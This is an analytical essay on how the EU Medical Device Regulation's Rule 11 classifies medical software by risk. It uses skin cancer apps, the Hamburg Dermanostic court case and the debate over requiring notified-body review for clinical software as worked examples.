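# What Medical Software Classification Rules Reveal About Tiering AI by Risk

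## How European law sorts medical devices into risk classes

In European law, a medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose and that does not work mainly the way a drug does. Sticking plasters and heart valves are devices, and so is much software. The main statute is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. *Cost-savings* (2025), a European Commission staff paper on reforming the rules, counted more than 38,000 device manufacturers in Europe, nine in ten of them small or medium-sized.

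The maker of a medical device itself declares that the device meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it across the EU. No European agency approves the device. *Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020), an introduction for developers, explains that the European Medicines Agency regulates only drugs and that Europe has no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for devices. Before the declaration, a procedure called the conformity assessment must show that the device meets the requirements. The device's risk class determines whether the company can carry out this assessment alone or must involve an outside organisation.

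### When software counts as a device

A program gets a risk class only if it is a medical device. The MDR defines a device by its medical purpose, which can be diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease; doing much the same for injuries and disabilities; investigating or modifying the body; or providing information from samples such as blood. Software that its maker intends for one of these purposes is medical device software.

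The Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee of member states that advises on the MDR, gives many examples of what counts as a device in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). A program that calculates a patient's risk of prostate cancer from ultrasound findings, age and laboratory results is a device. So is a program that trains children with dyslexia to recognise words faster. Invoicing, staff planning, e-mail and fitness apps are not devices. Neither is a simple search that retrieves records, though this exclusion does not cover a search function that contributes to a medical purpose. Keutzer and Simonsson's rule of thumb is that a program is probably a device if it does more with data than store, send or look it up, and does so for a medical purpose and for the benefit of an individual patient.

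All of this depends on the product's intended purpose, which the law defines as the use the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The definition does not include how doctors or patients actually use the product, or the technology inside it. Two companies could therefore sell very similar smartwatch code, one as a fitness app and the other as a way to detect arrhythmia by alerting users to irregular heartbeats, and only the second product would be a medical device.

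The MDR excludes general-purpose software, even when hospitals use it. This is sensible, because a company that sells spreadsheets can't be responsible for every doctor who uses one to work out a dose. In *When is Software a Medical Device?*, a legal analysis of the maker's intention, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) interpret the exclusion to mean that generic software can never be a device, whatever its users do with it.

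The Medical Device Coordination Group stresses that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. A staff-planning program that leaves an intensive care ward short of nurses could therefore do more harm than many diagnostic apps and still not count as a medical device. Risk is considered only after software qualifies as a device, to decide which class it belongs in.

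The manufacturer also makes the first judgement about its own product. According to Fimea's *Software*, a guidance page from the Finnish medicines agency, the manufacturer must assess whether its program is a device, almost always case by case. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so a claim on a sales page matters even if the label omits it, and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence for any medical claim. The Commission can also rule on whether a given product is a device, on its own initiative or at a member state's request, but only once somebody has noticed the product.

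### The four classes and what each one demands

The classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. Sticking plasters are in Class I, dental fillings in IIa, X-ray machines in IIb and breast implants in III. An annex to the MDR contains 22 rules for classifying products, and when several rules fit, the strictest applies. A device with several uses is classified by the most critical use its maker specifies. Software that drives another device, or influences how someone uses it, shares that device's class, while independent software is classified separately.

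The MDR, adopted in 2017, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its classification rules, however, rely on features that are easier to check, such as how long a product stays in the body, which organ it touches, and whether it delivers energy in a hazardous way. These features suit catheters and implants but are of little use for classifying a program that never touches the patient and can do harm only through decisions based on its output. The MDR therefore added Rule 11, which classifies software by the decisions it informs and how much harm those decisions could cause.

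For devices in Class IIa and above, the maker needs a notified body, which is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to assess devices. The maker chooses one with the right expertise and pays its fees. The maker may not apply to two at once for the same assessment and must disclose any earlier refusal. The notified body audits the company's quality management system (its documented procedures for design, testing, complaints and corrections) and examines the technical documentation, which explains how the device works and why it is safe. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the maker can then sign its declaration.

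| Class | Who checks the product before sale | Outside audit of the quality system | Routine reporting after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The maker alone | None | A surveillance report, updated when necessary, which authorities can request |
| IIa | A notified body, which examines the file of at least one device per category | Before certification, then at least yearly | A safety update at least every two years |
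| IIb | A notified body, which examines the file of at least one device per narrower product group, and of every device for most implants | Before certification, then at least yearly | A safety update at least yearly |
| III | A notified body, which examines the file of every device | Before certification, then at least yearly | A safety update at least yearly, which the notified body reviews |

Class I products that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments need a notified body only for those aspects. Certain familiar implants, such as sutures and dental crowns, are exempt from the file-by-file examination in Class IIb. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *European Commission expands list of well-established technologies under MDR* that the Commission had lengthened the list of exempt products. Makers of Class III devices, and of implants in any class, must as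 a rule run a clinical investigation, meaning a study on human subjects. Makers of other devices need to run one only if existing data leave a gap.

The duty to report serious incidents is the same in every class. A maker has to tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

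A Class I maker also needs a quality system, a technical file, a clinical evaluation and a plan for following the product after sale, but no one outside the company reads these documents before the first patient uses the product. In this process, called self-declaration, the maker prepares the file, judges it adequate and signs it. A national authority may ask for the papers later, but Ludvigsen and colleagues found the authorities' enforcement practice to be unpublished or non-existent, so a company would struggle to predict what would follow such a request.

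This makes the step from Class I to Class IIa by far the largest on the scale. The differences between the higher classes are mostly of degree. Moving from IIa to IIb changes how the notified body samples files and doubles the minimum frequency of safety updates. The sampling rules make no difference to a company with a single app, because that app will be sampled in either class. Class III adds more requirements, but the kind of reviewer and the kind of certificate stay the same. A company moving from I to IIa, however, goes from having no reviewer to having a permanent one. It has to find a notified body, pay it, wait for it, admit its auditors every year and submit planned changes to the approved design or intended use for its approval. That last duty affects software companies more than most, because they revise their products constantly.

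The same step also affects who checks the classification. If a maker and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the national authority decides. But a maker that has placed its own product in Class I has no notified body to dispute that choice. An error in the company's favour, which matters most at this boundary, can therefore go unnoticed until an authority, a competitor or a customer looks into it.

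### The older directives and why lawmakers replaced them

Before the MDR, Directive 93/42/EEC of 1993 covered most devices. It had the same four classes and broadly the same procedure, with manufacturers declaring conformity themselves in the lowest class and notified bodies assessing the higher ones. As a directive, it took effect through each country's own legislation, whereas the MDR applies directly throughout the EU.

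The earlier law mentioned software only twice, by Ludvigsen and colleagues' count. Its classification rules had been developed around physical products, and programs that only supplied information tended to end up in the lowest class. According to Keutzer and Simonsson, most standalone software, including apps, either was in Class I or did not count as a device at all. Makers of clinical software could and did certify their own products for sale. Even in 2021, when the new law was just taking effect, Google was preparing to launch a tool in Europe for identifying skin conditions, and Ludvigsen and colleagues noted that it was in Class I when they wrote.

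Keutzer and Simonsson trace the reform of the old system to safety problems with devices in general, not software in particular. They give most weight to the scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, also cites scandals over unsafe devices, along with technological progress and the wish for uniform rules across the EU. In the preamble, lawmakers call for stronger supervision of notified bodies, better clinical evaluation, closer monitoring after sale and convergence with international guidance.

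Breast implants were already in the highest class before the implant scandal, so a notified body had been involved throughout, but its review did not catch the fraud. The scandal is a good argument for supervising notified bodies more strictly, which the MDR does. It is not evidence that self-declared software had been hurting people, so the case for moving software up a class has to rest on other grounds.

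The change was still large. Niemiec expected most medical AI devices to fall into Class IIa or IIb under the new rule. Many manufacturers that had never dealt with a notified body would therefore need one.

### A transition that runs to 2028

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the MDR in April 2017. It was due to apply from May 2020, but they postponed it by a year, to 26 May 2021, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. New devices have had to meet its requirements since then. Certain devices already on the market under the old directives originally had until May 2024 to comply.

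In early 2023 the European Parliament and Council extended that deadline too, through the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), on the grounds that notified bodies lacked the capacity to assess every device in time, many manufacturers were unprepared and hospitals faced shortages. For devices already certified under the old directives, the new deadlines depend on risk class. Class III devices and most Class IIb implants have until 31 December 2027, while the remaining Class IIb devices and those in Class IIa have until 31 December 2028.

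A separate paragraph covers software that companies self-declared under the old directive but that now needs a notified body. Such software may stay on sale until the end of 2028, whichever higher class it has moved into. A Class III device that a notified body has already certified must complete the new procedure by the end of 2027. This is slightly perverse, because a program that has moved from Class I to Class III gets a year longer even though no outsider has ever assessed it.

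The extra time comes with conditions:

- The maker signed its declaration of conformity under the old directive before 26 May 2021.
- The product still complies with that directive and presents no unacceptable risk to health or safety.
- Its design and intended purpose have not changed significantly.
- By 26 May 2024 the maker had a quality management system that meets the MDR's requirements and had applied to a notified body.
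- By 26 September 2024 the two had signed a written agreement.

The ban on significant changes is the awkward condition for software, because a company that substantially improves its program can no longer sell it under the old rules. The MDR's requirements on surveillance after sale and incident reporting already apply to these products. But in December 2026 a hospital can still lawfully buy a diagnostic program that has been on sale since before the MDR applied and whose outside review is unfinished. The new classes have therefore not yet had their full effect on part of the market, and anyone judging their effects has to allow for this.

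The rules may also change before the transition ends. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad simplification of the MDR, including its classification rules. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal but added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026.

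Most clinical software reached patients without outside review under the old directive, but most of it needs that review under the MDR. A program's risk class now depends on what its maker says it is for and how much harm a bad decision could do. There is now a dispute over whether these two factors should determine which software gets outside review.

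## What Rule 11 says and why its guidance is disputed

Rule 11 is about 130 words long. It has one clause for software that informs medical decisions, one for software that monitors the body and one for everything else. The European Parliament and Council assigned the classes as follows:

| What the maker intends the software to do | Class |
|---|---|
| Provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
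| The same, where the decision may cause a serious decline in health or an operation | IIb |
| The same, where the decision may cause death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| Monitor physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitor vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

The decision clause matters most because it covers most clinical software, which it places in Class IIa or higher. A maker that wants to certify its own product therefore has to argue that nobody will use the output to decide on a diagnosis or treatment, which is hard to do for a product with a medical purpose.

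The monitoring clause overlaps with the decision clause, since people usually monitor a patient to decide something. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats it as a special rule for software that only monitors, and says it is meant to keep such software in the same class as equivalent hardware. In the group's examples, software that monitors vital signs continuously in intensive care is in Class IIb, while software that reads the same signs at a routine check-up or at home is in Class IIa. Oddly, this means that software that only monitors never reaches Class III, even if a missed alarm would be fatal.

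The group's 2019 guidance gave only one example for the catch-all clause, an app that works out a woman's fertile days from her temperature and cycle dates to help her conceive. That app is in Class I. If the maker sold the same calculation for contraception, the app would be in Class IIb under a separate rule.

### When software meets hardware or a second rule

Rule 11 works alongside two general provisions in the same annex. Implementing rule 3.3 places software in the same class as any device it drives or influences, and under implementing rule 3.5 the strictest applicable rule determines the class.

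The Medical Device Coordination Group shows how these rules work together using the example of a program that looks for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, in images from a laser scanner. The program also controls the scanner, which is in Class IIa, so rule 3.3 puts the program in Class IIa too. But the program provides information for diagnosing cancer, and the group reads Rule 11 as putting that in Class III. When the rules give different classes, rule 3.5 applies the higher one, so the program is in Class III.

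In effect, the group reads rule 3.3 as setting a minimum class. Software with its own medical purpose is classified by that purpose, but never in a lower class than the hardware it controls. Software without one, such as the remote control for a surgical robot, takes the hardware's class.

### One mole app, from Class I to Class III

For years, companies have sold apps that use a photograph taken by the user to rate the risk that a mole is cancerous. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, an evaluation of the Dutch app SkinVision, describes a neural network that labels each photograph as low or high risk and shows the user the result directly. Dermatologists also looked at every picture and could send a correction within 48 hours. The app was a Class I device.

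*Recent Advances in AI-Driven Mobile Health Enhancing Healthcare*, a literature review, summarises a 2021 article by Matin, who warned that many certified apps of this kind were in Class I. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review, found only two CE-marked apps still available and judged the studies of such apps too weak to support the apps' use.

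Under a literal reading of Rule 11, the same app moves from Class I to Class III, the highest class, with no change to its code. Class I includes sticking plasters, and Class III includes breast implants. The rule puts software in Class III if it provides information for a diagnostic decision that may cause death. The app's maker intends it to help detect cancer, so it informs a diagnostic decision. If it labels a melanoma as low risk, the user may decide not to see a doctor, and an untreated melanoma can kill.

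The app's class does not depend on how often it makes this mistake. In earlier validation work, SkinVision's network had a sensitivity of 87 to 95 per cent, meaning it missed 5 to 13 of every 100 cancers. A competing app that missed one in 10,000 would still be in Class III, because its errors could also kill someone.

The MDR's own definition of risk includes probability, yet the decision clause grades only severity. Suppose, for illustration, that one photographed mole in 500 is a melanoma and that the app misses one melanoma in ten. One photograph in 5,000 then leads to false reassurance about a melanoma, and only some of those patients would die because of the delay. Almost any medical decision could be fatal in some rare case, as when an app that gives advice on headaches misses a brain haemorrhage.

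The critics are right about the text, but there is a practical reason to leave probability out. When a maker classifies its product, the error rate is usually the maker's own estimate, and checking that estimate is a large part of a notified body's job. If a low estimate lowered the class, companies with the most optimistic estimates would get the least review. Severity is easier to judge from the intended purpose alone. However, this approach puts a great deal of software in high classes, and the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, warns that Rule 11 could further undermine Europe's capacity to innovate.

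### The grid that regulators borrowed

The Medical Device Coordination Group softened the rule in two ways in its 2019 guidance. First, it said that software moves above Class IIa if decisions based on its errors are "reasonably likely" to have an impact that may cause serious harm or death. The words "reasonably likely" are not in Rule 11, and they partly restore the consideration of probability that the legislators left out.

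The other was a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12, lists sixteen things that affect how dangerous medical software is, including the strength of the clinical evidence and whether the user can spot a wrong output. Only some of these can be identified from the software's intended use, so the forum grouped those into two factors: how serious the patient's situation is, and how important the information is to the decision.

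Each factor has three levels. A situation can be critical, serious or non-serious. Information can have these levels of importance:

- **Treat or diagnose:** someone will act on the output immediately or soon, for example because it detects a disease.
- **Drive clinical management:** the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by spotting early signs of disease or by triage, which means sorting patients by urgency.
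- **Inform clinical management:** the output is background information with less influence on the next step.

The combinations produce four categories, I to IV, which the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes as levels of impact on the patient or public health. The Medical Device Coordination Group placed an EU class next to each one. The table below shows the IMDRF category first and the EU class second.

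| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV → Class III | III → Class IIb | II → Class IIa |
| Serious | III → Class IIb | II → Class IIa | I → Class IIa |
| Non-serious | II → Class IIa | I → Class IIa | I → Class IIa |

Three of the nine cells are in IMDRF's lowest category: information that informs care in a serious situation, and information that drives or informs care in a non-serious one. The EU mapping puts all three in Class IIa, along with the three cells in Category II, and puts no cell in Class I. A program that offers background information on a minor complaint therefore needs a notified body, just like a program that diagnoses the complaint.

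The Medical Device Coordination Group had little choice about how strict to make the bottom of the grid. The group notes that the table leaves out Class I software, and the table illustrates only the decision clause, which starts at Class IIa by law. Committee guidance can't create a lower class than the regulation allows, so complaints that the grid is too strict there apply to the legislation.

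At the top of the grid, the guidance does depart from the text. Under Rule 11, a product's class depends only on the harm a decision may cause. The distinction between diagnosing, driving and informing comes from IMDRF, and it can lower the class by one or two steps. One of the group's examples is a program that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation. The group counts cancer as a critical disease but puts the program in Class IIa because the program merely informs the doctor. On a literal reading of Rule 11, the program belongs in Class III because a bad choice of chemotherapy may cause death.

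Under the grid, the mole app's class depends largely on the importance of the information it provides. If its maker claims that it detects melanoma, the app diagnoses a critical disease and is in Class III, as in the group's laser scanner example. If the maker claims only that it sorts moles by urgency so that users know whether to see a doctor, the app performs triage, which drives clinical management, so it is in Class IIb. If it only gives a dermatologist extra information to consider, it is in Class IIa. The literal reading puts all three versions in Class III, because a missed melanoma is equally dangerous in each.

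A company that relies on the lower result takes a legal risk, because a notified body, an authority or a national court may prefer the wording of the regulation. The guidance carries a notice that it is not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of EU law. IMDRF also wrote in 2014 that its framework was "not a regulatory classification" and needed more work before regulators used it as one. IMDRF (2025) has since published another paper on software risk, N81, and the European Commission (2025) has proposed replacing the text of Rule 11.

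### Whether the 2025 revision reopened Class I

The Medical Device Coordination Group revised its guidance in June 2025 but kept the grid and the melanoma example. Much of the new material concerns AI, products made of several modules, and how precisely makers must describe a product's intended purpose. Under the revised text, the intended purpose must include any non-medical function that the medical part of the product depends on.

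The changes to classification point in opposite directions. In 2019 the group had already written that the decision clause is "generally applicable" to all medical device software, because its wording describes how all such software works. The revision adds that the clause is not limited to products for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, and gives the example of software that estimates a person's risk of developing a disease. It also puts into Class IIa a product that analyses, say, the position of the vertebrae or the stiffness of the arteries to prevent illness, because the product could reveal a disease.

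But the revision also adds an example of a Class I product, an app for people who have difficulty speaking, for instance because of cerebral palsy or aphasia. The user selects symbols by touch, head movement or eye gaze, and the app turns them into speech.

The revision therefore supports both sides. A company hoping to stay in Class I can point out that the catch-all clause now has two examples, one of them for people with serious neurological conditions, so some software clearly falls under it. A sceptical notified body can answer that the group has just widened the decision clause, which already applied to nearly everything. The decision clause can't cover all medical device software, or neither example could be in Class I. "Generally applicable" leaves room for exceptions, but the group does not explain how to recognise one.

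One of the two Class I apps helps a user conceive and the other helps a user talk. Nobody uses the output of either to choose a diagnosis or treatment. This suggests that Class I remains open to aids of this kind but not to software that analyses patients and advises on their care, so a mole app gains nothing from the revision.

Software that delivers a therapy is harder to classify. The revised guidance lists several such programs as examples of devices, including the dyslexia trainer, a virtual-reality program that eases phantom limb pain after an amputation and a set of simulations for people with eating disorders. These programs treat the patient directly and need not inform anyone's decision about treatment, so a strict reading of Rule 11 could put them under "all other software", which is Class I. The group's broad reading of the decision clause would put them in Class IIa. The group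 does not give their class, so a maker could argue for either.

### The Hamburg dermatology judgment

In June 2024 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg had to classify a dermatology app that does no image analysis. According to *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS, patients photographed a skin problem and filled in a questionnaire about their medical history, and a dermatologist sent back a diagnosis and, where necessary, a prescription. The maker had placed the app in Class I and certified it itself.

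A competitor took the app's maker to court. *Unfair competition law consequences of inaccurate risk classification of medical devices* (Tietjen, 2025) names the maker as Dermanostic and the competitor as Onlinedoctor. According to a scathing blog post about the dispute by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, the competitor had been on the market since before the MDR applied and so benefited from the transition period. It was already preparing for Class IIa, at a cost of €40,000 to €80,000 for the auditors alone. Dermanostic had entered the market later and was not paying these costs.

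The courts disagreed about the app's class. Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, reports that the Regional Court of Hamburg decided in January 2024 that the app did not belong in Class IIa or above. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court banned the maker from selling the app until it was certified in Class IIa, IIb or III. *Report Produktrecht*, a German digest of product law, lists a September 2023 order in which the higher court had already dealt with the classification of a dermatology app.

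The appeal turned on the word "provide". Dermanostic argued that its app merely passed on what patients had entered, without evaluating any of it, and that this was not "providing information" in the sense of Rule 11. CMS sets out why the court disagreed:

- A distinction between simple and more sophisticated ways of providing information would create uncertainty.
- Dermatologists used the information to make diagnoses, and mostly had nothing else to go on.
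- The patient's answers determined which questions came next, so the software influenced what the doctor got to see.
- A narrow reading would conflict with the MDR's aim of a high level of health protection.

The court also rejected the idea that software belongs in Class IIa only if it makes care decidedly riskier than a visit to the doctor.

The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), a German association of digital health companies, criticised the ruling because doctors have long used paper questionnaires, and the digital version could now face much higher hurdles. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* presents the legal objections. One is that the patient provides the information and the app only forwards it. Another is that the MDR ties a device's class to its intended purpose and inherent risks, so a court should ask what concrete risk the app adds. On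 this view, forwarding a photograph does not in itself make a misdiagnosis more likely, especially as the dermatologist can ask for a better picture, and no conformity assessment can stop a doctor from misreading one.

The argument about concrete risk seems to me the strongest of these, though the adaptive questionnaire weakens it. If the questionnaire skips the wrong question, the doctor can miss something, and a notified body could check for that. OpenRegulatory's objection, that the court's logic would make fax machines, WhatsApp and Microsoft Word medical devices, is less convincing. Rule 11 applies only to products that are already devices, and general-purpose software is not.

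A better question is whether the Dermanostic app was a device at all, but CMS explains that the court did not have to decide this because both companies accepted that it was. CMS suspects that the maker wanted device status to qualify for tenders and for reimbursement by public health insurers. OpenRegulatory notes that the 2019 guidance lists telemedicine systems under communication systems, which are normally not devices. At the stage of the case OpenRegulatory describes, neither the court nor the defendant mentioned this guidance. In the 2025 revision, the Medical Device Coordination Group goes a little further, stating that telemedicine software is not a device if it only transfers and displays information for monitoring and does not interpret it. It is unclear whether this would have exempted the Dermanostic app, since its stated purpose was to examine skin changes.

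Under the court's reading, removing the AI from the mole app would not return it to Class I. Even if the app only collected photographs and answers for a dermatologist, it would be in at least Class IIa. The court did not say which of the three higher classes applied. A literal reading of Rule 11 would put the app in Class III, because a dermatologist who overlooks a melanoma in a photograph may cause a death.

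The court also remarked that software that makes diagnoses itself already falls under Rule 10, which covers diagnostic and monitoring devices generally. Rule 10 puts devices for direct diagnosis in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if the patient is in immediate danger, and never in Class III. If only Rule 10 applied, an app that diagnosed melanoma on its own could be in the same class as one that just forwarded the picture. The Medical Device Coordination Group avoids this result by also applying Rule 11 and using the stricter of the two classifications.

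### What happened to the app

Dermanostic withdrew the original app and released a new version with a reworded purpose and a fixed questionnaire. The competitor asked the court to enforce the ban against it. In January 2025 the court refused, according to Tietjen, because the new version differed significantly from the old one. The court did not have to decide whether the new version was in the wrong class.

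The company later obtained a Class IIa certificate anyway. Dermanostic's *Gebrauchsanweisung* (2026), the instructions for the current app, states that the app is meant to collect medical information in a structured way and improve patient management in remote skin examinations. It warns that the app cannot replace skin cancer screening at a doctor's practice and that some risk of misdiagnosis remains, as in any consultation with a specialist. The Class IIa certificate for such a product suggests that the notified body did not take "may cause death" literally.

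### Why the answer can depend on the place

The Hamburg judgment decided one case between two companies, in fast-track proceedings. CMS expects that makers will still have room to argue about Rule 11, depending on a product's purpose, its functions and how people use the data. Practice may differ even within Germany. Although the strictest known reading of the rule comes from a Hamburg court, OpenRegulatory describes Hamburg as a place where companies could still bring Class I software to market under the MDR, and thinks this would probably not be possible in Berlin. It offers no figures, and its explanation, that the Hamburg authority may lack staff or expertise, is a guess.

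The case reached court because of German competition law. A company that sells a device after the wrong conformity assessment gains an unfair advantage over rivals that paid for the right one, and those rivals can ask a civil court for an injunction. Tietjen points out that the seller must then stop distribution immediately, which can threaten a company with a single main product. CMS considers this remedy unusually severe by international standards. A German competitor can therefore challenge a Class I label that no notified body has reviewed, while in countries without such a remedy the maker's own classification is more likely to stand.

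## The case for outside review of most clinical software

Organisations that pay for care offer the clearest defence of Rule 11's breadth. The European Social Insurance Platform (ESIP), which represents 46 statutory insurance bodies in 19 EU countries and Switzerland, objects to the Commission's plan to rewrite the rule. ESIP's *On the Proposal for a Regulation amending the EU Medical Devices Regulation* (2026) argues that standalone medical software should by default stay under a notified body's oversight, which means at least Class IIa. DSV (2026), which speaks for Germany's social insurers at EU level, calls it unacceptable for most decision-support software to fall into Class I.

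In the MDR's preamble, lawmakers justified self-declaration for Class I devices on the grounds that they pose little danger to the body, but did not explain why most clinical software belongs in a higher class. Defenders of outside review have since supplied reasons in separate papers on insurance, patient safety, liability and consumer tests.

### How wrong information hurts people

A diagnostic program causes harm only through what people do, or fail to do, because of its output. *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes how a false negative from a home self-test can lead to a missed diagnosis or a skipped screening test, and a false positive to needless worry and further testing. A mole app can fail in the same two ways. The European Patients' Forum (EPF, 2026) similarly warns that biased AI outputs can lead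 to clinical mistakes.

Harm of this kind is hard to trace to the software. When a breast implant ruptures, the surgeon who removes it can see what failed. But suppose an app rates a mole as low risk, the user waits, and a dermatologist finds an advanced melanoma eighteen months later. The dermatologist may never hear about the app. Even if the patient mentions it, nobody can be sure the patient would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner. The maker must report serious incidents it learns about, but it will probably never learn about this one.

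This weakens the main alternative to checking products before sale, which is to deal with the bad ones afterwards. The German Medical Association (2026), which takes no position on Rule 11, describes preventive checks and enforceable claims for damages as two ways to protect patients, and argues that any cut to the checks calls for stronger rules on damages. But to claim damages, a patient misled by software would have to show both that the output was wrong and that it changed a decision. If few patients can do that, liability offers little protection, and patients depend more on the checks before sale.

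Surveillance after sale has a similar problem, because it depends on users noticing and reporting faults. IDF Europe (2026), the European branch of the International Diabetes Federation, says patients and health professionals need training on when, how and to whom to report. Even reported faults are not always fixed quickly. According to EPF, some corrective actions take years, and devices withdrawn in one country can remain on sale in another.

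If harm from software goes untraced, incident databases might hold few reports of it whether software is hurting many people or hardly anyone. Defenders of outside review therefore can't point to a count of injuries and have to rely on evidence about how accurate the products are.

### One error, many users

Software also repeats its mistakes, so an app gives much the same wrong answer to everyone who has the same kind of mole. A dermatologist's blind spot affects only that dermatologist's patients, and a colleague may notice it.

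In the earlier illustration, one photograph in 5,000 led to false reassurance about a melanoma. At that rate, a doctor who examined 5,000 moles a year would make one such mistake a year, while an app that rated a million photographs would make 200. The app's errors might also be concentrated in one group of people. If the training images included few melanomas on dark skin, for example, users with dark skin could get most of the false reassurance, and taking a second photograph probably wouldn't help them.

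The same uniformity makes software easier to repair, since one update can correct an error for every user. But someone has to find the error first, and for the reasons above it may not show up in ordinary use.

Buyers are badly placed to find it. Niemiec lists the problems that researchers had identified in studies of medical AI, including products already on the market:

- Developers tested some systems on the same dataset they had used for training, which can make a system look more accurate than it is.
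- Most studies looked back at existing data, and few followed patients in a working clinic or randomised them.
- Studies reported different measures of accuracy, so a buyer could not easily compare two products.
- Outsiders often could not get the data and code needed to repeat a study.

That was the position in 2022, and access to the evidence is still limited. IDF Europe points out that detailed clinical evaluations and full study files go to notified bodies and authorities, not to the public. For a Class I product, no notified body reads them. A large university hospital could run its own trial of a diagnostic program, but a family doctor or someone worried about a mole can't. It makes more sense for one competent reviewer to examine the file before sale than for thousands of buyers to guess what is in it.

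### The record of self-declared skin apps

Makers have sold skin cancer apps based on their own declarations of conformity. The 2020 systematic review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* found nine studies of six apps, and the two CE-marked apps still available had very different results.

| App | Evidence with a confirmed diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SkinScan | One study of 15 lesions, 5 of them melanomas | Missed all 5 melanomas and raised no false alarms |
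| SkinVision | Two studies of 252 lesions, 61 of them cancerous or precancerous | Detected 80 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the harmless ones |

In these studies, clinicians chose the lesions and took the photographs, and many images could not be evaluated, so home users might have got worse results. The reviewers concluded that the CE marking process did not adequately protect the public.

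These studies are old and small, and they tested earlier versions of the apps. Five melanomas are too few to measure an app's accuracy, though missing all five is worrying. SkinVision's 80 per cent figure had an uncertainty range of 63 to 92 per cent, and the validation work mentioned earlier gave higher figures. A user could have found estimates that SkinVision misses between one in twenty and one in five cancers.

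Newer evidence is more favourable to SkinVision. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, published in 2023, compared the insurance claims of 18,960 people who had used the app with those of 56,880 similar people who had not. Among users, 6.0 per cent had a claim for a cancerous or precancerous skin condition, against 4.6 per cent of the others. The gap was much wider for benign growths and moles, at 5.9 per cent against 1.7 per cent. The app may have helped people find some cancers earlier while also leading to many visits about harmless spots. Some of the difference could also be due to who used it, since people who download a mole app may already be worried about a mole.

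So a self-declared product can be useful. But SkinScan and SkinVision carried the same CE mark, and users couldn't tell from it that SkinScan had missed every melanoma in its only study while SkinVision had found most of the cancers in its studies. The defenders' argument is strongest here, because they only need to show that people can't tell good Class I software from bad, not that most of it is bad.

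### Would a notified body have caught the weak products?

These studies show that weak products reached the market under light rules, but not that a notified body would have stopped them, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Notified bodies compete for clients, and *Medical device regulation (MDR) in health technology enterprises* (Huusko, Kinnunen and Saranto, 2023) reports criticism that this competition is hard to reconcile with a public health role. When lawmakers agreed the MDR, EPF welcomed it as the way to "a safer and more robust system", but noted that the quality of notified bodies' work had been uneven.

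A more recent case involves continuous glucose monitors, sensors that many people with diabetes use to decide how much insulin to take. The monitors need a notified body's certificate, but IDF Europe reports that substandard ones have reached the market, in some cases with serious consequences. It attributes this to the lack of minimum performance requirements for the monitors, which leaves each notified body to interpret general rules in its own way.

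Defenders conclude that the EU should give reviewers better standards, not fewer products to review. IDF Europe wants the Commission to set common specifications, which are binding minimum requirements, for accuracy and study design. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) wants common specifications for AI-based standalone software, covering proof of clinically meaningful performance before sale and criteria for when an update needs a fresh assessment. ESIP cites a mechanical ventilator for which a panel of independent experts reviewed the notified body's report and found too little clinical data to judge the device. Outside review did catch that problem, but only at the second review, after the notified body's.

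This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A reviewer wouldn't have to repeat a clinical trial to ask why a melanoma app's validation included only five melanomas, or whether the developer had tested the app on the images used to train it. But Niemiec found that the EU's guidance on clinical evaluation didn't specifically require randomised trials, studies at several sites or testing on outside data. Two notified bodies could therefore treat the same limited evidence differently. Outside review gives somebody the chance to catch a weak product, but measuring how often that happens would require studies of products that have passed review.

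### Probability, and how high the classes should go

Defenders have two replies to the objection that Rule 11 ignores probability. One, made earlier, is that a maker's own error estimate shouldn't decide whether anyone checks it.

Total harm also depends on the number of users, since a low error rate per photograph can still add up to many false reassurances. When a company classifies a new app, it doesn't know how many people will use it. A rule that exempted products with a low risk per use could therefore exempt the ones that do the most harm in total.

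Both replies support an independent check before sale, which Class IIa already provides, but neither justifies putting the mole app in Class III. ESIP, speaking for the insurers, likewise asks for Class IIa as the normal minimum and doesn't argue that most software should go higher. It makes an exception for devices containing open, self-learning AI models, which it would put in Class IIb or III regardless of Rule 11. That would depart from classifying software by its purpose.

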